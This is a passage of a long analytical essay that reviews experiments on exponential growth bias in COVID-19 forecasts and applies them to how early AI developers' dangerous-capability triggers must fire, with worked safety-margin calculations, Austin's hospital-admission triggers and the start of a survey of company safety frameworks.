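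In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then guessed how many cases there would be in 15 days. One group guessed only that number. The other first guessed the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and its final guesses were 173% higher on average. This group was also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did not predict better when they went one year at a time. Going step by step probably helped in the 2020 study because each step was exactly one doubling. Participants who knew the doubling time and moved forward three days at a time only had to double the number five times, while the participants in the 1970s had to work out the growth factor themselves.

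In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study in November 2020 with 124 students from introductory politics courses in Germany. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number for 9 April. The treatment group also read that the easiest method was to double the figure every three days, and had space to write down the steps. Its estimates were on average 142% higher than the other students'.

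The replication matters because Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15% of the American participants had not read the question properly or had clicked at random. Random answers do not cancel out in this task, because a guess can be millions too high but cannot fall below zero. The German answers did not show this pattern, yet the effect was nearly as large.

Higher guesses are not always more accurate. Doubling 50,000 every three days gives 1.6 million by 9 April. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) used data for a separate experiment that put the real count at 556,676 on 11 April. A student who followed the instruction perfectly would have guessed about three times too high, because growth had slowed. Working in steps helps people apply a constant rate, but they still have to judge whether the rate will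 last.

The effect on opinions was narrower in Germany than in the United States. Approval of limits on social contact rose by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time school attendance did not change significantly. One significant result out of four (p = 0.037) is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the American studies. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people can easily see how fewer contacts slow a virus, whereas most already accepted masks.

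### Doubling times and deadlines

People understand the same growth better when it is described by a doubling time rather than a growth rate. Schonger and Sele tested this online on 25 and 26 March 2020 with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). A 2021 paper further analyses the same experiment, so the two papers count as one trial.

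The students imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day, others that they were doubling every three days. Schonger and Sele then asked either how many cases there would be in 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million. They asked the same about slower growth, of 9% a day or one doubling every eight days. They paid the students a fixed fee and asked them not to use calculators. The percentages in the table are the shares of students who underestimated the growth.

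| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a growth rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases in 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Days to a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |

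Under fast growth, the quantity doubles ten times in 30 days. The median student answered as if it doubled about four times when given the growth rate, and about eight times when given the doubling time. In Wagenaar's formula with a = 1, giving the doubling time instead of the growth rate raises β from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. This is a large improvement for a change of wording, but the median answer was still only a quarter of the correct one.

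The doubling time helps because it already accounts for compounding. Someone who reads "doubles every three days" only has to count the doublings and multiply, while a reader of "26% a day" has to notice that each day's 26% applies to a larger number than the day before. Schonger and Sele suggest that people convert growth rates to doubling times by dividing 72 by the percentage, a variant of Bartlett's rule of 70 that is more accurate when growth is fast.

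Asking students for a length of time helped even more. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days, so the student does not have to picture a huge number. Individual answers varied widely, though the medians were correct. The students who had only a growth rate may also have been guessing in whole months, since their median answers to the three questions about time were 30, 60 and 90 days.

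Asking about time has not always worked so well. Participants in Wagenaar and Timmers's duckweed experiment overestimated the time left, and LEAP's AI experts gave a later date for an eight-hour time horizon than their own growth forecast implied. The Swiss students had a fixed rate and only needed to apply it, whereas the duckweed participants had to judge the rate by watching the screen and the AI experts had to decide whether a recent rate would continue.

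Phrasing a question in terms of time helps most when someone has already measured the doubling time accurately. On 18 March 2020, the British Prime Minister's papers included a doubling time for COVID-19 that was too long, and no change of wording could have corrected that error.

### The benefit of slowing growth down

Decision makers can seldom stop exponential growth, but they can more often slow it. Slowing it has drawbacks, so they need to know what it would achieve. Mitigation bias is the tendency to underestimate the benefit of slowing an exponential process.

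Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would prevent over 30 days. The measures would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, or equivalently lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. The correct answer was about 985,000 cases. The median answer was 8,600 among students given growth rates, less than 1% of the correct number, and 82,000 among students given doubling times, or about 8%. The answers were too low for 94% of the first group and 87% of the second.

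Some of this underestimation follows directly from exponential growth bias. A student who expects only 15,000 cases without measures cannot think that the measures will prevent 985,000. But most students also underestimated the benefit relative to their own forecasts. A student's estimate of the cases prevented should equal their forecast for fast growth minus their forecast for slow growth. Among students who were asked about the measures first, 66% of those shown growth rates and 76% of those shown doubling times gave a smaller number.

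The order of the questions made a large difference. Schonger and Sele (2021) calculated how much students' answers about the measures rose for each extra case in the gap between their two forecasts. A consistent student's answer would rise by one case. Among students who had not yet made the forecasts, it rose by only 0.37 cases with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. Among those who had made both forecasts first, it rose by 0.69 and 0.81, respectively. Forecasting both outcomes before judging a measure seems to remove much of the extra error, although the forecasts themselves remain too low.

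Asked how much time the measures would gain before the millionth case, participants gave a median answer of 60 days when shown growth rates and 50 days, the correct answer, when shown doubling times. The calculation is easy with doubling times because reaching a million cases takes ten doublings, and the measures make each one five days longer. Calculating the number of cases prevented is harder because it requires two exponential forecasts and a subtraction.

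People who judge a benefit correctly may still not think it outweighs the drawbacks. Fifty days may sound less impressive than 985,000 infections, and Schonger and Sele did not ask whether either description made students more willing to accept the measures.

### Knowing about the bias

At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele showed the students the fast-growth question again and asked how most other participants had answered it. Among students who had forecast case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said that the others' answers were too low. They were right, but their own answers were also far too low. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which persists after a person recognises it.

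The result shows that the general awareness people had picked up by late March 2020 was not enough to protect them from the bias. The German students had heard politicians and journalists warn of exponential growth for months, and those without extra help still underestimated it. However, the result does not establish whether teaching people about the bias works, because nobody assigned students at random to learn about it. The question was also about other people, and someone may believe that everyone else underestimates growth and still trust their own guess, which would fit the overconfidence that Levy and Tasoff found.

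In the second American study, participants read a warning and a doubling time together. Awareness alone did little in Switzerland, so most of the effect in the American study probably came from the doubling time.

Living through an epidemic does not reliably correct people's estimates either. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports a test of 334 Mechanical Turk workers in 43 countries in March 2020. People in countries with at least 1,000 reported cases underestimated growth more than people in countries with fewer than 100. The countries differ in many other ways, so the epidemic may not have caused this. But if a few weeks of watching cases rise taught people how fast they can grow, people in the countries with more cases should have underestimated growth less. The Israelis in Keren's study, who judged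 rising prices better than Canadians did, had lived with hyperinflation for much longer than a few weeks.

### Numbers, graphs and scales

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether people predict growth better from numbers or from graphs. They randomly assigned participants to see real case counts from an unnamed country as either numbers or a graph. Participants saw three consecutive weeks of data and predicted the next two. Those who saw numbers showed significantly less bias, regardless of their age or education and whether the data came from an early or late phase of the epidemic. The result agrees with Wagenaar's older estimates of β, which were lower for graphs than for tables.

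Showing people numbers did not remove the bias. Across the whole experiment, the median prediction for the second week of an early outbreak was 1,081 cases, while the real average was 9,189. Levy and Tasoff had already concluded in 2017 that a simple graphical aid was unlikely to eliminate the bias.

A graph with a logarithmic axis might work better. Each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, instead of adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The labels might read 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. People extend straight lines accurately, so a logarithmic axis ought to help them, but earlier studies disagreed about whether it does.

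In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that those studies had used different tasks. They tested 95 students in Vilnius, 47 of whom studied foreign languages and 48 computer science. Each student saw invented daily COVID-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one kind of axis. The table shows how many answered correctly.

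| Task | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which period cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country a third one would come to resemble | 60% | 96% |

Students read past data better on an ordinary axis but judged what would happen next better on a logarithmic one. About half of those with a logarithmic axis mistook equal distances on it for equal numbers of cases. When asked to predict an actual number, students guessed too low with an ordinary axis and too high with a logarithmic one. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that guessing too high is often the safer mistake, for instance in an epidemic.

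The computer scientists were more confident than the language students but did no better on any of these tasks. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately with linear axes than with logarithmic ones.

The students then read two slides explaining their graph and answered the same questions again. With an ordinary axis, the share who correctly chose which country the Czech Republic would resemble rose from 61% to 93%. The computer scientists' average prediction for Czech cases on day 10 rose from 414 to 615, and the language students' rose from 282 to 406. The correct number was 640. Mathematical training made no difference before the students read the slides, but it seems to have helped them learn from the explanation.

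How much of the improvement came from the lesson is hard to determine because no group answered twice without one. The students also knew they could change their earlier answers, and the second graph had extra labels and gridlines. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues acknowledge that the slides may simply have made people look more carefully.

### Feedback and ready-made forecasts

The most impressive results come from Banerjee and Majumdar, who compared four corrections in one experiment with 631 Mechanical Turk workers in India. Participants saw US case counts from March 2020, again without the country's name: 338 on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. They predicted the count on day 35, which was actually 556,676, and earned a $0.50 bonus for coming within 5%.

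| Group | What participants did or saw | Average prediction for day 35 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Predicted day 35 directly | 33,325 |
| Steps | Predicted days 15, 20, 25 and 30 first | 118,844 |
| Feedback in numbers | Also saw the real count after each prediction | 495,668 |
| Feedback in graphs | Saw the same feedback as a graph | 500,233 |
| Forecast | Worked in steps and saw a model's range before each prediction | 480,460 |

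Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that feedback and forecasts eliminated the bias, but the comparison is uneven. People in the feedback groups had seen the real figure for day 30 before they predicted day 35, so they were predicting five days ahead, while people without a correction were predicting 25 days ahead. The forecast group saw a range for the number it had to predict, from a model that the researchers had fitted when they already knew how the outbreak had gone.

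The benefit of feedback looks smaller over single five-day intervals. On average, the feedback groups missed about 35% of the growth in each interval, and the forecast group missed 47%. People in the feedback groups still underestimated the growth in the next interval, but each new count stopped their errors from building up.

The step group is a fairer comparison because it had exactly the same information as the group without a correction. Its average prediction was 3.6 times as high as that group's, but still 79% too low. Nobody told these participants the doubling time, so steps appear to help a little even without it.

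Feedback lets people notice when growth slows, which the other corrections do not. If cases had kept growing as fast as they did in the first ten days, they would have reached about 3.3 million by day 35, nearly six times the real number. Someone who understood exponential growth perfectly could easily have predicted that many, and steps or a doubling time would only have made the mistake more likely. A participant who saw the real count every five days would have noticed the slowdown.

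Feedback can correct exponential growth bias only if results arrive quickly and are easy to understand. Laboratory participants learn when they see the right answer after every guess. The players in Levy and Tasoff's dog-food game did not learn; they saw the consequences of their choices, but not how far their estimates had been from the truth.

The corrections also reduced how much people invested. Participants could invest up to 50 cents in the unnamed country's stock market. For the outcome on day 35, those without a correction invested an average of 45 cents, the step group 31 cents, and the other three groups between 15 and 19 cents. Banerjee and Majumdar argue that better estimates made people more cautious. But the groups that worked in steps also made several investments in a row, which alone might have changed their behaviour.

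Another group predicted a series in which each number was 2.87 times the last, with no mention of a disease. Its predictions were as biased as the step group's, so fears or hopes about the virus probably do not explain the errors. The researchers did not test feedback or forecasts on this series.

### Money, calculators and teaching

Neither extra data points nor higher rewards for accuracy reduced the bias, and a calculator hardly helped Cordes's business students with the hardest questions. Participants in both of Banerjee and Majumdar's experiments earned bonuses and were still badly biased, but neither experiment had an unpaid group for comparison, so the effect of the bonuses is unknown.

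Teaching people about exponential growth or the bias has had mixed results. Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which it partly reduced the bias: the American coronavirus research and a field experiment by Song on compound interest and pension contributions in China. They also cite two in which it had almost no effect: Levy and Tasoff's survey and a study of American college students by Bryan Foltice and Thomas Langer.

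One explanation for the mixed results is that a lesson on the formula does not help someone who never thinks of using it. As Schonger and Sele describe it, a person must first recognise that a process is exponential, and then distrust their intuition enough to calculate instead.

Schonger and Sele also describe three misconceptions that make exponential growth harder to recognise: that all growth is either linear or exponential, that only exponential growth continues without limit, and that exponential growth is always fast. They consider the third potentially dangerous, because someone who holds it may look at the flat early part of a curve and conclude that the growth is not exponential.

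### Who took part and how long the effects lasted

These results cannot be averaged simply. In their review of infectious disease research, Berg and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, because the studies differed too much in their methods and what they measured. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Correction | Effect | When measured | Participants |
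|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and doubling time, compared with neither | Past growth judged more accurately, more support for distancing | Same session | US online workers |
| Steps of one doubling, compared with a single guess | Estimates 173% higher | Same session | US online workers |
| Steps and advice to double, compared with a single guess | Estimates 142% higher | Same session | 124 German politics students |
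| Doubling time, compared with growth rate | Median of 256,000 instead of 15,000 (correct: about 1 million) | Same session | Swiss students outside science and technology |
| Asking for time, compared with asking for cases | With doubling times, 21% underestimated fast growth instead of 67% | Same session | Swiss students outside science and technology |
| Numbers, compared with graphs | Significantly less bias | Same session | 334 online workers in 43 countries |
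| Logarithmic axis, compared with ordinary axis | 96% instead of 60% right about future growth, but 42% instead of 86% read a value correctly | Same session | 95 Lithuanian students |
| Two-slide lesson, compared with answers before it | 93% instead of 61% right about future growth on an ordinary axis | Same session | Lithuanian students, no untreated group |
| Steps without a doubling time, compared with a single guess | Average of 118,844 instead of 33,325 (correct: 556,676) | Same session | Indian online workers |
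| Feedback after each step, compared with steps alone | Average of about 500,000 instead of 118,844, with more information | Same session | Indian online workers |
| Forecast range, compared with steps alone | Average of 480,460 instead of 118,844, with the likely answer in view | Same session | Indian online workers |

These comparisons come from seven experiments, none of which tested officials or working experts or measured the effects weeks later. All seven tested corrections on the spread of an infectious disease, so they don't show whether a correction works for an unfamiliar process.

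The lack of later measurements matters more for some corrections than for others. A lesson is useful only if people remember it months later, when they read a new test result. Nobody has to remember a doubling time printed in every report, although readers might stop noticing it.

The lack of tests on unfamiliar processes is harder to get around. By late March 2020, people had seen the virus overwhelm hospitals in Italy. Lammers and colleagues think this may have made them unusually ready to accept a correction, which could help explain why a short instruction worked when earlier attempts had failed. A committee reviewing an AI model's early scores on a new test of dangerous abilities would have no such example, and quite possibly no reliable doubling time either.

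## How early a trigger has to fire

A safety team that has measured a doubling time can calculate how early its trigger must fire, without picturing the curve. The illustrative calculation below uses round numbers and does not come from any company's policy or published study.

### The safety margin

Let C be the danger level, the level of an ability at which serious harm becomes possible, and let T be the time the ability takes to double. Let L be the lead time and E the time between tests. Let g be the elicitation gap expressed as a factor, so g is 2 if a model could do twice as much as the test shows.

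In the worst case, the team runs a test when the score is just below the trigger, so nothing happens. By the next test the score has grown by a factor of 2^(E/T), and the trigger fires. While people argue about the result and build the safeguard, the score grows by another 2^(L/T). The model's real ability is g times the score. To keep it from passing C before the safeguard works, the team needs

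trigger ≤ C / (g × 2^((L + E)/T)).

The divisor is the safety margin, the factor by which the trigger sits below the danger level.

Suppose the ability doubles every 4 months, which is close to recent estimates for the time horizon. The safeguard takes 6 months, the team tests every 3 months, and the tests show half of what the model can do. The margin is 2 × 2^(9/4), or about 9.5. With a doubling time of 7 months, it would be about 4.9. The table uses the 4-month case and sets the danger level at 100, so the trigger is about 10.5.

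| Month | Score | Real ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 10.5 | 21 | The team runs a test and the trigger does not fire |
| 3 | 18 | 35 | The team tests again and the trigger fires |
| 9 | 50 | 100 | The safeguard starts working |

In month 0, someone who took the score at face value would think the danger level was 13 months away, when it is 9.

The formula applies when people keep gaining access to more capable models while the team works. If a developer instead holds back every new model, a trigger that fires four months late delays release by roughly four months.

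### Planning in a straight line

Leaving g aside, a planner might extend the last doubling as a straight line. The ability grew by half of its present level over the past 4 months, so the planner would expect it to gain an eighth of that level every month. Over the 9 months of test gap and lead time, the planner would expect growth by a factor of 2.1, but the true factor is 4.8.

On a scale where 100 is the danger level, the planner sets the trigger at 47 when it should be at 21. The ability grows from 47 to 100 in about 4.3 months, but the safeguard can take 9 months, so it could arrive about 4.7 months late. By then the ability would be more than twice the danger level.

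People shown Wagenaar's tables of rising numbers typically perceived only a fifth of the growth rate. A planner who did the same would allow for growth by a factor of 1.4 and be more than 7 months late.

The delay caused by exponential growth bias depends heavily on how long the safeguard takes to put in place. The straight-line planner is less than a month late if the test gap and lead time add up to 2 months, but 11 months late if they add up to 18. The bias is therefore a much bigger problem for a security programme that takes a year and a half than for a filter that engineers can switch on next week.

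### If the doubling time shortens

The doubling time is in the exponent, so halving it squares the growth factor that the margin has to cover. The table keeps the 9 months of test gap and lead time and sets g back to 2. The last column shows the result for a team that set its trigger assuming a 4-month doubling time, again with worst-case test timing.

| Real doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Margin needed | Safeguard arrives |
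|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 | 18 months early |
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 4.9 | 7 months early |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 9.5 | on time |
| 3 months | 8 times | 16 | 2 months late |
| 2 months | 23 times | 45 | 4.5 months late |

The lower rows are plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for the recent speed-up. If a 4-month doubling time shortened by a factor in that range, the necessary margin would be from 15 to more than 200. These margins are not a forecast, because the assessment covers a single company, but they show that the necessary margin depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, which even METR knows only roughly.

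Forecasters who expected fast progress did not anticipate this acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, which they convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model.

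Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may soon cross the threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that it already has. Once a company crosses such a threshold, every other trigger it calculated from the old doubling time is too high.

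### How often to test, and how far to trust the result

In the formula, an extra month between tests increases the margin as much as an extra month of lead time. Testing monthly instead of quarterly reduces the margin in the example from 9.5 to 6.7. If testing stays quarterly, shortening the lead time from 6 months to 2 reduces the margin to 4.8, and having the safeguard ready in advance reduces it to 3.4.

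A team that tests again only when it notices a large improvement has no fixed E. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google DeepMind's framework for relying on this approach, because a jump in ability may already be too large for the safeguards to handle by the time anyone notices it. The paper recommends frequent tests on a fixed schedule.

The elicitation gap is harder to estimate than the calendar time. Some of it comes from the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two such systems. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with the first and 6.0 with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 minutes with the first and 164 with the second. Those differences are within METR's ranges of uncertainty, and three models run on its larger set of tasks scored almost the same with both systems.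 On this evidence, changing the tools changes the result by a factor of about 1.5 at most. But METR compared only two competent systems, and a determined user could build a better one after months of trying.

The margin also has to allow for ordinary measurement error. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. Revising the tasks can also move a model across a trigger. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR updated its tasks in January 2026, so a three-hour trigger would have fired on the new tasks but not on the old ones, even though the model had not changed.

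METR probably underestimates models' time horizons, because it calculates how long tasks take people by averaging only their successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

Naam, by contrast, finds that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models do in real work, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If the same were true of a dangerous ability, g would be far below 1 and a much smaller margin would be enough. It may well be true of office work, but assuming it for an attack is riskier, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model, can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

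Test designers often build in a margin without calculating its size. Karnofsky explains in his Carnegie Endowment paper that most current tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to have the dangerous ability. A model should therefore pass the test some time before it becomes dangerous, but designers cannot work out how many months before from the difference in difficulty alone.

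### Waiting until harm is visible

If the trigger is harm itself, it cannot fire until the ability has reached C, so its margin is at most 1. The formula gives a required margin above 1 whenever L is above zero, even if the team tests every day and the tests miss nothing. With a 6-month lead time and a 4-month doubling time, the ability reaches 2.8 times the danger level by the time the safeguard works. An unbiased forecaster would be just as late if the rules required waiting for harm.

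Waiting makes sense if society can put up with the early harm while it prepares a response. A mild harm can also be an early sign of a worse one, and cities used hospital data this way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Hospital admissions in Austin

Austin, Texas, ordered residents to stay at home on 24 March 2020. The order drew on a model described in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*. The model projected that waiting two more weeks would bring the peak in demand for care forward by four weeks and leave the city short of intensive care beds. On 1 May the state made the city relax its restrictions. The mayor and the county judge then wanted to know when to bring them back.

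*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) proposed a trigger based on the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. The city would lock down when the average passed 80, or 215 from the end of September 2020. It would reopen when the average fell back below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them. The researchers chose these numbers by simulating the epidemic and looking for the fewest days of lockdown that kept the chance of overfilling the hospitals to 1% or less.

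The table gives their projections up to September 2021, counting the 38 days of lockdown before May 2020.

| Policy | Days of lockdown | Hospitals | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | Within capacity | 81 |
| No further lockdown | 38 | 80% over capacity | 2,957, before counting deaths from lack of care |
| Triggers of 80, then 215 | 135 | Within capacity | 2,929 |
| Trigger of 50 | More than 285 | Within capacity | Not reported |

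Using a more cautious trigger of 50 instead of 80 would have more than doubled the time in lockdown. Hospitals overflowed under triggers looser than the recommended ones.

The deaths column shows how much depends on the choice of C, the danger level. Duque and colleagues set it at full hospitals because everyone agreed on preventing that disaster. Their trigger prevents overcrowding but still allows about as many deaths as having no further lockdown, not counting the deaths that overcrowding would cause. A team that picks the wrong danger level can fail to prevent the harm it cares about even if it calculates its margin perfectly.

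In the simulation, admissions pass 80 in mid-June and the number of patients in hospital peaks in late July. Officials cannot shorten that delay of several weeks, because people who are already infected continue to fall ill. Duque and colleagues left out the time a city takes to respond to the order, and say that planners could add a buffer for it. The real trigger should therefore have been below 80.

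The result also depended on the assumption that protecting the city's most vulnerable residents would cut their risk of infection by 95%. If it cut the risk by only 80%, the triggers had to fall to 30 and 110, and the time in lockdown rose to almost a year.

Austin used a more elaborate version with four stages of restrictions, which Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. This reduced C in the formula by 40%, so the city lowered its triggers for the two strictest stages. It entered the strictest on 23 December. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January at just below 200.

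This evidence comes from one city in one winter, and the system's designers wrote the account. The narrow escape could reflect a well-chosen trigger or good luck. The designers also used simulations to compare Austin's rule with one modelled on France's, which imposed the strictest measures when COVID-19 patients filled 60% of intensive care capacity. The French rule reacts later because intensive care fills up some time after admissions start to rise.

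| Signal for the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions (Austin) | 2.7% | 14 |
| Intensive care occupancy (France) | 38% | 39 |
| New cases (Harvard Global Health Institute) | 0% | 42 |

Hospitals overflowed more often with the later signal, and the lockdown had to last longer because it began when the epidemic was larger. The Harvard rule never failed in the simulations, but it kept the city closed three times as long as Austin's rule did.

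### The price of firing early

A large margin also has drawbacks. In the table above, a team that plans for a doubling time of 4 months when the true figure is 12 has its safeguard running 18 months before anyone needs it. During that time a filter may block legitimate biologists, and a developer may hold back a harmless product while its rivals release theirs. Karnofsky mentions that early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is about to pull ahead. Such a clause becomes more tempting the more often a trigger fires long before any danger.

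Lower triggers also produce more false alarms. A model may pass a test because it has memorised similar questions from its training data. In Austin, an outbreak in one nursing home could push up admissions without any wider spread, so Duque and colleagues wanted the triggers to guide officials, not bind them. Averaging admissions over seven days removed some of the noise but delayed the response by a few days. Repeating a surprising test before acting has a similar effect, so a safety team should include the time the repeat takes in its lead time.

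Credibility is harder to measure, but it mattered to officials in Austin. When they lowered the triggers in October 2020, they delayed the announcement until admissions had begun to rise, because they feared that an unexplained change would reduce public trust. A company's executives could similarly stop paying attention if its alarms keep turning out to be premature. None of these studies measured how many false alarms people will tolerate.

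The right margin depends on how harmful it is for the safeguard to be early compared with late. Let a be the harm from each month it is early, and b the harm from each month it is late. Moving the trigger a month earlier avoids b if the safeguard would have been late, and adds a if it would not. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of being late is above a/(a + b).

To see how this affects the margin, suppose the doubling time is still 4 months but the team is unsure about g. The team puts a 40% chance on its tests showing the model's full ability, a 30% chance on them understating it by a factor of 2, a 20% chance on a factor of 4, and a 10% chance on a factor of 8.

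| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Acceptable chance of being late | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 9.5 |
| 4 times | 20% | 19 |
| 50 times | 2% | 38 |

A team that fears a catastrophe should therefore plan for the worst plausible value of g, while a team worried about a moderate harm can plan for a mid-range value. The calculation probably gives margins that are too small, because it counts every late month as equally bad. If the ability keeps doubling, the fifth month without a safeguard is likely to be worse than the first.

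Making the first response less disruptive also affects when triggers should fire. When Yang and colleagues allowed only a mild stage and a full lockdown, the best policy locked the city down at 90 admissions a day, for a median of 65 days. With an intermediate stage that began at 20 admissions, the lockdown could start at 120 and lasted 14 days. An AI developer could similarly use a low trigger for extra testing and hiring, and a higher one for delays.

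### If growth levels off

If the ability follows an S-curve, growth slows before it reaches the ceiling, and the team has more time than the formula predicts. The difference is large only when the danger level is close to the ceiling. With g left out and the same 9 months to cover, pure exponential growth requires a margin of 4.8. On a logistic curve, the required margin is 4.4 if the danger level is a tenth of the ceiling, 2.9 if it is half, and 1.8 if it is four-fifths.

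A team can use the smaller numbers only if it knows where growth will level off. Duque and colleagues could estimate this because an epidemic runs out of people to infect. They expected 79% of Austin's population to have had the virus by October 2021, and they expected a late wave to subside without another lockdown. This is probably why their later trigger could be as high as 215. Nobody has a comparable estimate of where growth in AI will level off.

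Fitting a curve to early data does not reveal the ceiling on growth. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, no one could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with unlimited perfect measurements.

The errors are also dangerous because fitted S-curves tend to predict a slowdown too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues fitted S-curves at successive dates, and each fit placed the turning point close to the day of the forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasters have likewise been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production for decades. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data also had too low a ceiling, which models passed within months. A team that shrinks its margin because a fitted curve is about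 to bend will often do so too soon.

Growth might also stop for good after it has passed the trigger and before it reaches the danger level, in which case the safeguard was never necessary. If the team in the last table thinks this is as likely as not, its best margin falls from 9.5 to 4.8 when late months cost twice as much as early ones, and from 19 to 9.5 when they cost four times as much. At 50 times the cost, it stays at 38. (If growth stops before it reaches the trigger, the commitment costs little more than the tests.)

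Even odds are probably too high for so short a period. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who do not understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The same rule gives about 10% for the 9 months in the example, which is too little to change any margin in the table. The rule is a crude substitute for knowledge, and the essay's examples are all of people who expected a slowdown too early. The Ebola forecasters made the opposite mistake when they extended an exponential for too long.

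### From a test score to harm

So far we have assumed that C is known. In practice, no one knows which test score corresponds to serious harm, and this is the weakest part of the calculation. An error in C has the same effect as an error in g. If the real danger level is a quarter of the team's estimate, the team loses two doublings. In the example that is 8 months, nearly as much as the lead time and the test gap together.

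In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing scale. For each way of carrying out an attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how freely people can use the model. A test score affects the total by changing the estimated chance of success.

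For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence of AI's ability comes from a test in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. But the numbers that link ability to cost, such as how many more attacks AI would make possible, are their own assumptions, presented as illustrations.

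Their formula also shows why harm can rise abruptly while a score rises slowly. An attack with several steps works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A model with an 80% chance at each of 32 steps completes the whole attack less than once in a thousand tries. At 95% a step, it succeeds about one time in five. An increase of less than a fifth in the step score therefore raises the chance of a successful attack about 240-fold. A margin calculated from the growth of the step score would be far too small.

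Scores can also jump, as the best MATH result did in June 2022, and no testing schedule can detect a jump partway through. If a new model might score three times as high as the trend predicts, the team needs three times the margin, or about 29 in the original example. Even without jumps, a fixed multiple may give different amounts of time at different points on a scale, since Fithian found the time-horizon scale to be uneven.

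For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of an estimate of harm. This threshold does not require C, but it cannot fire until progress has already begun to accelerate. For biological weapons, the subject of Karnofsky's example, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number.

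## How AI companies and governments set their triggers

In 2023 Anthropic wrote a numerical safety margin into its policy. It dropped the number a year later, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not contain one either. All three companies still have capability thresholds, but they differ in how often they test, how much warning they allow for and what they have promised to do when a model crosses a threshold.

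### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

- A model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model can stand in for the rare specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
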